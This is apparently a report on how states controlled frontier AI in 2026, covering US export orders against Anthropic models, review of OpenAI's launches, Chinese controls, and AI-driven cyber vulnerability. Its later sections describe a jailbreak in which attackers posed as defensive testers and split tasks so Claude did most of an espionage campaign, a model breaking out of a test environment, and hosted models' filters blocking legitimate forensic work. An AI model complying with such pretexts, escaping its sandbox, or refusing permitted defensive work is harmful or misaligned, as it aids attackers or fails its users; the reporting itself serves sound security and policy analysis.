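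Some observers suspected that hostility to Anthropic was another motive for the order, because the company was already in court with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans at first to restrict comparable models from other companies. Within two weeks, however, it was restricting OpenAI as well. That makes hostility alone a weaker explanation, although the government sent OpenAI a request rather than an order.

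### Is use of a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation allows the department to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce has regularly sent confidential letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

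Even if the models are controlled technology, the order depends on an export or something the law treats as one. Harvard Law Review considers two possibilities: sending or taking the technology out of the country, and a deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify because the recipient gets the technology itself, whereas a customer who asks Fable 5 a question gets only an answer.

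Commerce would therefore have to show that answering a question "releases" the model, which its own past statements make difficult. In a 2016 rule, the department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which are still on its website, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if those users received neither the technology nor the source code.

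The department will probably reply that foreign laboratories can still partly copy a hosted model by training on its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer turns into object code that the machine can run but people can barely read. Skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

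This comparison is persuasive, though it may understate how practical a threat distillation is. But a rule against distillation would target customers who send enormous numbers of questions, and would not need to stop a Canadian programmer from asking for help with a bug.

Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids the problem of release. Export law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. A model's answer containing attack code might therefore count as technology, and the user does receive the answer. This is probably the government's best argument, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not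 mention particular answers.

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. That suggests many of its members thought existing law did not cover such use. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has, so this is only modest evidence against the order.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for trial lawyers and employs Canadian programmers in Canada, brought the first challenge on 23 June. It said losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that no statute authorised the order, and that the major questions doctrine requires clear approval from Congress for a power this large. It also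 invoked a law that protects the flow of "informational materials" across borders.

A week later Commerce withdrew the controls, which allowed the government to argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption exports ended the same way, after the government relaxed its rules. When a government withdraws or relaxes controls before a court rules on them, it can use the same legal theory again later.

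### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 and had been showing the model to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the initial release to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported.

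The preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for the organisations on his list. For the next few days, only users the government had accepted could use the newest models from both companies. OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

OpenAI made many changes in the weeks before the public release, during what Altman called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval to proceed after additional testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began.

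In June officials had intervened after Anthropic's launch, which meant withdrawing a product people were already using. Intervening before OpenAI's launch did less damage. It also attracted less scrutiny, because there was no order for a customer to challenge in court.

### Rules that only some companies have read

The officials met their 1 August deadline for the framework, but the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). By early September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted it published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large developers had read the framework but most open-source developers had not.

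A company that knows the procedure can plan its launch around it, so secrecy helps the companies that are already ahead. Secrecy also makes little sense for developers of open-weight models, who most need to know the rules beforehand because they cannot withdraw a model after release.

In early September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review under the new process, which he called "productive". The public has little else to judge the process by because, as CBS News noted, neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place.

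Nothing suggests that the government has given up the reviews it began in the summer, but the administration then seemed to move back towards leaving the companies alone. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord under which the companies agreed to monitor their models and submit to outside audits. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, officials and the companies set the first deadlines. The companies are to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported.

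### Voluntary review or licensing?

The most developed case against the administration is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. It argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because the government now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. Conner also used the same label in a Lawfare article in October. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, was also critical, calling the approvals an "almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS.

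The administration replies that developers take part by choice. Formally this is right, because Order 14409 requires nobody to submit a model, and a developer that ignored a request to delay a launch would not break any law. OpenAI also contrasted its voluntary restriction with Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026).

But a developer deciding whether to agree has to consider what might happen if it refuses. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request in June and lost both models within hours or days. After that, any company with foreign customers has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as keeping the goodwill of a large customer or avoiding blame if someone misused GPT-5.6. Still, it went along with the limited launch while publicly calling it bad news.

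The arrangement is probably less orderly than the word "licensing" suggests. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, and a rejected applicant can challenge the decision. American officials have something closer to an informal veto, which they can use on one model and not the next. The known delays have lasted weeks. The veto also depends heavily on the threat of another export order, so a court could weaken it badly by ruling that use of a hosted model is not an export.

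An informal veto is in some ways easier to abuse than a licence. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee, or holding back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the present rules outsiders would have great difficulty finding out if it had.

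The Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. That concession is reasonable, because there is a strong argument for acting fast on a reported flaw. That argument does much less to justify what came later. Officials approved OpenAI's customers one by one to test a model before its wide release, which they had known about for a month, and they have had since August to publish the procedure they now follow.

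## How do China and other states control their AI developers?

The Chinese government needs emergency letters less than the American government does, because it already had many ways to influence private AI companies before frontier models existed. In 2026 it began using them to keep models, money and researchers in the country. Most other states have no frontier developer to control, so they try to make sure that nobody can cut off their access to frontier AI. The American order of June 2026 showed them how hard that is.

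### Steering without owning

Before offering a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company must pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can therefore delay a launch through routine procedure. The Communist Party also has organisations inside many private companies and can use them to convey its wishes without publishing a rule. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". State-owned enterprises are important partners for developers, and under the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the government is to buy and lease computing services and evaluate models. A developer that wants public contracts or scarce chips has good reason to cooperate.

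Officials can also use data rules to put pressure on a company. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), citing Gizmodo, reported that in September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, on suspicion that they had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

Seizing a laboratory would add little to these powers. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider it only in exceptional cases, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious accident, or a laboratory that had become indispensable and still resisted guidance. Even then, it expects Beijing to tighten licensing and party supervision first. It also finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories share Anthropic and OpenAI's deep involvement in military work, though such work would be easier to hide in China.

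### Keeping companies, money and people at home

Manus makes an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as market research on its own. Its founders started in China and later moved the headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and completed the purchase early the next year. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January and stopped two co-founders from leaving China in March. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, then ordered the parties to cancel the deal, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

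The agency claimed authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because teams in Beijing and Wuhan had built its product, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said the lesson for founders was "if you start in China, you stay in China." Someone briefed on the order told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning, since a finished deal is hard to undo. But the order did undo the deal. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again and that some users might lose their data as a result.

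Beijing also wants to influence who invests in its AI companies. In April the NDRC and other regulators reportedly told Moonshot and another start-up, StepFun, to refuse American money unless the government approved it, and told ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to let shareholders sell to American investors without clearance. *China to curb US investment in tech companies*, a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, relies on unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg. Moonshot's later behaviour supports the report. By August the company was dismantling the offshore structure through which foreigners had invested and moving their stakes into its mainland business, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Многословный (2026) in *ИИ-стартап Moonshot AI отложил выход на биржу из-за требований Пекина*. Washington had already limited American investment in some Chinese AI companies.

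Rules in force since 1 June let Chinese officials review the technology and staff that leave the country, as well as the capital. The rules cover experts a company sends abroad and training courses it runs there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

Reports that China restricts AI developers' travel are only partly confirmed. In May, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval to go abroad (republished in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). By September officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The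 industry ministry did not respond to either report. The government has, however, published rules, in force since 15 September, that allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological" security (AFP in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). These rules give officials a legal basis for stopping an AI researcher from leaving the country, but they don't confirm that officials keep a list of researchers who need permission.

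### The draft controls on exporting models

In mid-2026 China's commerce ministry reportedly called in large technology companies to discuss whether to restrict exports of their best models, according to Business Standard. As a result, on 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Beijing used the catalogue for similar purposes in 2020, when it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The new controls were still a proposal on 3 December, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*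 (2026).

The draft would ban some exports outright, including AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure or defence systems. For the most capable general models it would require a licence to export weights, source code or architecture. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out three thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- Training the model took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
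- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October. The largest had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had passed the second threshold of 2 trillion parameters. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just below that number. Such a model might still qualify under the ranking test. Officials would have a lot of discretion, since the draft does not name a ranking body and a top-ten place on a single narrow measure could be enough.

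Foreigners could keep using a controlled model over the internet without a licence, because the ministry treats only a transfer of the technology as an export. Putting the model on servers abroad would count as a transfer. In June the US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite view when it demanded a licence for foreigners to use models whose weights stayed in America. The Chinese approach makes more commercial sense, because developers can keep selling to foreigners while the weights stay in China, where the government can reach them.

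The October announcement immediately required companies to register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk points out that this includes any change that gives a foreigner control of Chinese technology. A deal like Manus's would now need registration, and once the catalogue is final it would also need an export licence. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to an account affiliated with state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week to release models openly and license them abroad.

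China still had no single national AI law when the Chinese news organisation Caixin (2026) reported on the government's plans in November. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the agency was speeding up legislation that would include safety standards for AI from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reported that developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws, but would get transition periods and room to experiment. A vice-minister of justice had already called comprehensive AI legislation a priority for 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), so the November announcement mostly added urgency and detail.

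### Who gains from open weights, and who from closing them

Chinese developers started behind the Americans and, according to ChinaTalk, published their weights to gain trust and users around the world, giving up revenue in exchange. Publication can also lead to sales. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few companies can afford to run it themselves, and most would rent it from a cloud provider. In August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3 services, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

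The Chinese state uses open models as a tool of foreign policy. They reach governments that do not want to depend on Washington, and they get other countries to build on Chinese technology. The commerce ministry promised extra help with exports needed for joint work by members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China promotes, according to IT Home's transcript of the ministry's answers (2026).

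Restriction mainly serves the security agencies. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson also report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba may have withheld the weights for security, but doing so also lets it charge everyone who uses the model.

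Business Standard asked whether China's restrictions reflected security fears or economic nationalism, and leaned slightly towards security because cheap models had been extending Beijing's economic power. The draft contains some of both. A ban on exporting malicious-code generators makes sense only as a security measure, while requiring licences for weights but leaving paid internet access unrestricted is what a government would do to protect its companies' income.

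As a compromise, the ministry would grant licences automatically for open-source releases, so developers could export them after registering, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. If the final rules keep these terms, most open releases can continue. But the government will know what its developers are exporting, and it could stop issuing licences automatically if a model alarmed officials. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

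### Does compulsion slow the laboratories down?

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington, but that "compulsion is not the same as frontier performance". China's best laboratories need elite engineers, open research networks and freedom to experiment. A laboratory that loses researchers and spends its time answering to officials could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power. Travel restrictions make this worse, because they give ambitious engineers who might otherwise have stayed a reason to leave China before they become important enough to need permission.

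The argument is plausible, but there was little evidence for it by the end of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, after the Manus order and the first reports of travel curbs, and claimed that it rivalled the leading American models on some tasks. K3's release doesn't refute the argument, since most of the work on it must have been done before those measures, and a shortage of talent would take years to become obvious.

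The clearest delays come from the American government. Since 19 November, it has required a licence for large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in foreign data centres, starting at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s. Moonshot fears that the interval between its major models will grow from six months to a year or more, according to a Reuters report relayed in *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). Z.AI had planned its next flagship for November, but Reuters' sources now expect it in early 2027 or later. Its training was already running late, so the rule can't explain the whole delay. American developers have also become better at blocking distillation. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a contract for computing power in Indonesia in the week the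 rule was announced.

The American rule may also strengthen Beijing's control. Moonshot rents its computing power and has preferred foreign suppliers, which put that part of its business partly beyond the Chinese government's reach. The Cairo Review lists a loss of control over computing, for example through offshore data centres, as something that could push Beijing towards nationalisation. If Moonshot has to train its models in China, it will compete for chips that are scarce there, and officials influence who gets them. Chinese chipmakers supplied 41 percent of the domestic market for AI chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

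### States without a leading developer

A government with no frontier developer cannot decide who gets the best models, but it can make itself harder to cut off by supporting a domestic model, even a weaker one. RUSI lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Falcon in the Middle East, among others. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, which saves much of the cost of training. Nobody can take back the weights Singapore has already downloaded, but Alibaba has kept its newest flagship closed, so Singapore cannot count on getting the next version.

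India's government gives domestic AI developers money and computing power, and Kalash cites reports that it could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. Developers in India are subject to Indian law rather than to the US Commerce Department. For now, many Indian businesses use Chinese models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that China's October draft makes future releases and commercial use less certain for them. India could therefore lose access to advanced models because of a decision in either Washington or Beijing.

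The Gulf states rely on sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money, much of it from oil and gas, and can pay for very large data centres. The European Union is raising capital for what it calls AI factories and gigafactories. These projects still need chips, and the best ones come from American companies. The November rule required licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, none of which is an American adversary. A country that owns a data centre may therefore still need the American government's permission to import advanced chips for it.

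Britain has made itself useful to developers. Its AI Security Institute tests both American and Chinese models, including Kimi K3, which broke out of the institute's test environment. British intelligence agencies got Mythos through the institute. Testing gives a government expertise and early warning, but no right to continued service. Britain's early review of Fable 5 did not exempt the country from the American order in June. The EU's AI Act does not oblige a developer to keep supplying Europeans either.

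### How allies responded to the June cut-off

Anthropic's shutdown came just before a G7 summit in the French town of Évian. President Emmanuel Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusions. Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and news emerged that the White House and the company were working on a way to assess the severity of model flaws. The allies, whose citizens had lost access, had no formal part in that work.

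At about the same time, the European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package that includes European AI tools and more computing infrastructure. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Projects this large take months to prepare, so the order probably caused neither, but it gave their supporters a much better argument. It is unclear whether a group of mostly defence companies can build a frontier model. Even Mistral, the French company that leads in Europe, had lost a lot of ground in the preceding months, according to Business Standard.

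Promises from American companies offer limited protection. After Trump's tariff announcements in 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure Europeans by pledging to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. But a lawsuit takes at least weeks, and Anthropic switched off its models the evening it received the letter. A European hospital or bank that cannot tolerate such an interruption needs a second model it can run itself, which at present is often a Chinese one.

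### How much can each state control?

China can control some part of each of the five things a state may try to monopolise, while most states without a frontier developer have real power only inside their own borders.

| | China | Most states without a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can restrict exports of unpublished weights | Can hold copies of open models, but not deny them to others |
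| Release | Can delay launches at home and license releases abroad | Can set conditions only for their own markets |
| Use | Can regulate use at home and cut off foreign users of hosted models | Can regulate use at home, but not guarantee supply |
| Knowledge | Can limit travel and foreign takeovers, but not recall published research | Can train and try to keep their own researchers |
| Inputs | Influences data, power and domestic chips, but lacks enough of the best chips | Can build data centres, but usually import the chips |

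A few small states are exceptions because they control key inputs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands can delay chipmakers around the world even though it has no frontier developer. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of those chips, has similar power.

China's control over its developers does not give it a monopoly over what their models can do. As long as American models are better, a Chinese ban on exporting weights would not deprive the NSA of any capability. It would mostly hurt companies and governments elsewhere that cannot get the best American models or do not trust Washington to maintain their access.

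## How do the same AI capabilities make states more vulnerable?

The models that help a state attack its rivals also find flaws in the state's own software, and its rivals can use similar models. A state that builds its defence around frontier AI also depends on suppliers it may lose, files that a spy can copy, training data that nobody has fully read, and agents that sometimes exceed their instructions. Exclusive state control helps most against theft and misuse, but it does little about the other weaknesses and makes some worse.

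### Flaws in everyone's software

Countries that spy on each other mostly run the same software, so when one country's AI model finds a flaw in a foreign ministry's computers, the same flaw often exists in that country's own computers.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for zero-days, which are previously unknown security flaws. Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and wrote a report with a demonstration of any flaw it found. Another copy then checked whether the flaw was real and important. The oldest flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an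 attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total, which almost any government could afford, and turned up several dozen other findings.

Mythos Preview was also much better than Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, at writing programs that exploit flaws. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the improvement to general advances in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A developer would therefore struggle to build a model that was excellent at repairing flaws but useless for exploiting them.

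The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran independent tests, some of which require a model to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. A harder test simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. A newer version later completed it in six of ten, and also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor was small.

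These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with network access, faced no active defenders, and was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is only partly reassuring for a state, which has to protect local councils and hospitals as well as its spy agencies.

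The best evidence of how many flaws there are comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations the model so that they can repair their own software. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were high or critical. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on.

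One flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, such as a bank's. The mistake was in wolfSSL's code, not in the mathematics of its ciphers, but an attacker could still have used it to steal passwords that customers typed into a fake copy of the bank's website.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the programmers, often volunteers, who maintain open-source projects. They had fixed 75, partly because many of the reports were only weeks old. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

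Outsiders have reason to be cautious about these figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust data it will not release. The security company VulnCheck examined the project's public record after five months and found many discrepancies, though it agreed that such models are very useful for finding flaws. If Schneier is right about Mythos's abilities, states are more vulnerable, because their rivals can find the same flaws with other models.

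### What happens to a secret stockpile

The NOBUS ("nobody but us") argument assumes that others will not find the flaws an agency hoards. Before these models existed, RAND estimated that others found about 5.7 percent of a stockpile each year. If AI raised that rate to a hypothetical 50 percent, then by the earlier rediscovery formula, others would have found 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent, of a stockpile after five years.

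| | At 5.7% a year | At 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until others have found half the stockpile | about 12 years | 1 year |
| Share found within five years | 25% | 97% |
| Chance that 20 flaws all stay secret for a year | 31% | about 1 in a million |
| New flaws needed each year to keep 20 secret | about 1 | 10 |

AI will probably make others much more likely to find the software flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret. Agencies prefer flaws that are hard to find, but Mythos Preview found some that people and automated tools had missed for decades. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Two countries that run similar models on the same code will also probably find many of the same flaws.

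But most published results concern popular open-source programs. The flaws an agency knows about in specialised telephone equipment or industrial machinery might stay usable for longer. Even after others discover a flaw, an attacker can exploit it until users install the repair.

When an agency keeps a software flaw secret, the software's maker may find and fix it, so the agency can no longer exploit it. A rival may also find the flaw and use it against the agency's own country, which is still exposed because the agency didn't report it. A higher rediscovery rate makes both outcomes more likely, which strengthens the case for reporting flaws promptly. An agency with a good AI model also loses less by reporting an old flaw, because it can find new ones with less effort.

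Exclusive control of one model would keep the rediscovery rate for stockpiled software vulnerabilities low only if rivals had no comparable model. The best open models are months behind the best closed ones, so a state could protect a stockpile this way for months at most.

### Who needs the model first?

After the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the department to reverse the decision, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The letter said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported.

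The dispute was largely about "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Attackers can turn them into weapons, but security teams need them to see how serious a flaw is and to check that a repair works. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said no fix could stop Fable 5 from writing them without making it less useful to defenders. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported experts' fears that developers would remove such abilities to avoid punishment, while Chinese developers and hackers kept theirs.

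The letter's two main arguments are in tension. According to the letter, other models, including a Chinese one, could do what had alarmed officials. If so, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders could also have switched to those models. The signatories may reply that Fable 5 was still better for their work overall, which is plausible. Many of them use such models every day, so they have an interest in keeping access and also know firsthand how losing it affects their work.

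The main argument for restricting access to a model is that a short head start lets defenders fix their software before attackers get the same model. Anthropic gave this reason for launching Glasswing. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also described a limited "defenders' window" before AI-enabled attacks became far more common.

A head start of a few months gives defenders time to fix a newly reported flaw. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to repair on average, and by convention its finder waits about 45 more days before publishing the details so that users can update, which makes about two months in total. Open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, so most users could be protected from a flaw reported on the first day before open models caught up. But when Anthropic published its figures, it had yet to report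 827 confirmed serious flaws, and reviewers had not yet checked about 4,450 others. A few months is too short to clear that backlog unless many more people work on repairs.

Wider access would help some defenders more than others. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects already have more reports of flaws than they can handle. Companies can act on what they find because they repair their own code. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Governments can also repair their own systems. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search its computing platform for unsafe settings, and fixed several real problems.

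The head-start argument supports giving many trusted defenders early access to a model, which is nearly the opposite of reserving it for the state. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked for such an expansion in May. In June, however, a Commerce Department order left defenders with no head start, since even vetted organisations lost access to Mythos 5. Foreign defenders matter too, because attackers can enter American networks through a partner abroad. Peter Swire, a specialist in cybersecurity law, told Scientific American that "if major European banks go down, that hurts the United States."

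### Losing a capability overnight

The order also showed that a customer can lose a model within hours and wait more than two weeks to get it back. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". A foreign government that relied on either model for its network defences would have had to replace it that night.

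In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned the administration that businesses and allies would plan around the risk of sudden restrictions, perhaps by adopting Chinese models. Some laboratories could not even have used their own products under a similar order, since foreign-born people make up as much as 70 percent of technical staff at the leading ones, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. (Some of them will be citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.)

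Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the cut-off taught other countries to treat dependence on American AI as a risk. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, which they present as a response to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but the model must have been trained before the order. They also report that Chinese open-weight models had reached about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, up from under 2 percent of all OpenRouter traffic in late 2024. Most of that growth came before June and probably owes more to low prices than to fear of Washington. Many governments wanted their own models regardless of the cut-off. Brookings counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 such projects in 2026.

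A supplier's own rules can also make a capability unavailable, even without a government order. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an intruder who had broken into its systems. It first tried leading hosted models, but their filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to prepare a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence away from an outside supplier.

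Using several suppliers helps only if they are unlikely to fail together. If each of two suppliers has a 5 percent chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, and those events are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05). But if one government can cut off both, the chance may be close to 5 percent. A small-scale example came in late June, when American officials were deciding who could use the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

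A state with exclusive control over its AI developers need not worry that a company will refuse to serve it, but it can still cut itself off, as the US government did when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. If exclusive control means combining the laboratories into one national project, a single failed model or security breach could affect every agency at once. Exclusive control also makes other countries more vulnerable, because their access depends entirely on a foreign government's goodwill.

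### Theft and misuse

A rival can use a model without stealing it. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed them with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Anthropic's model Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, while humans made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

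Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for most of this and published few technical details that outsiders could verify. But if its account is right, a Chinese group used an American model to attack American companies with only ordinary accounts.

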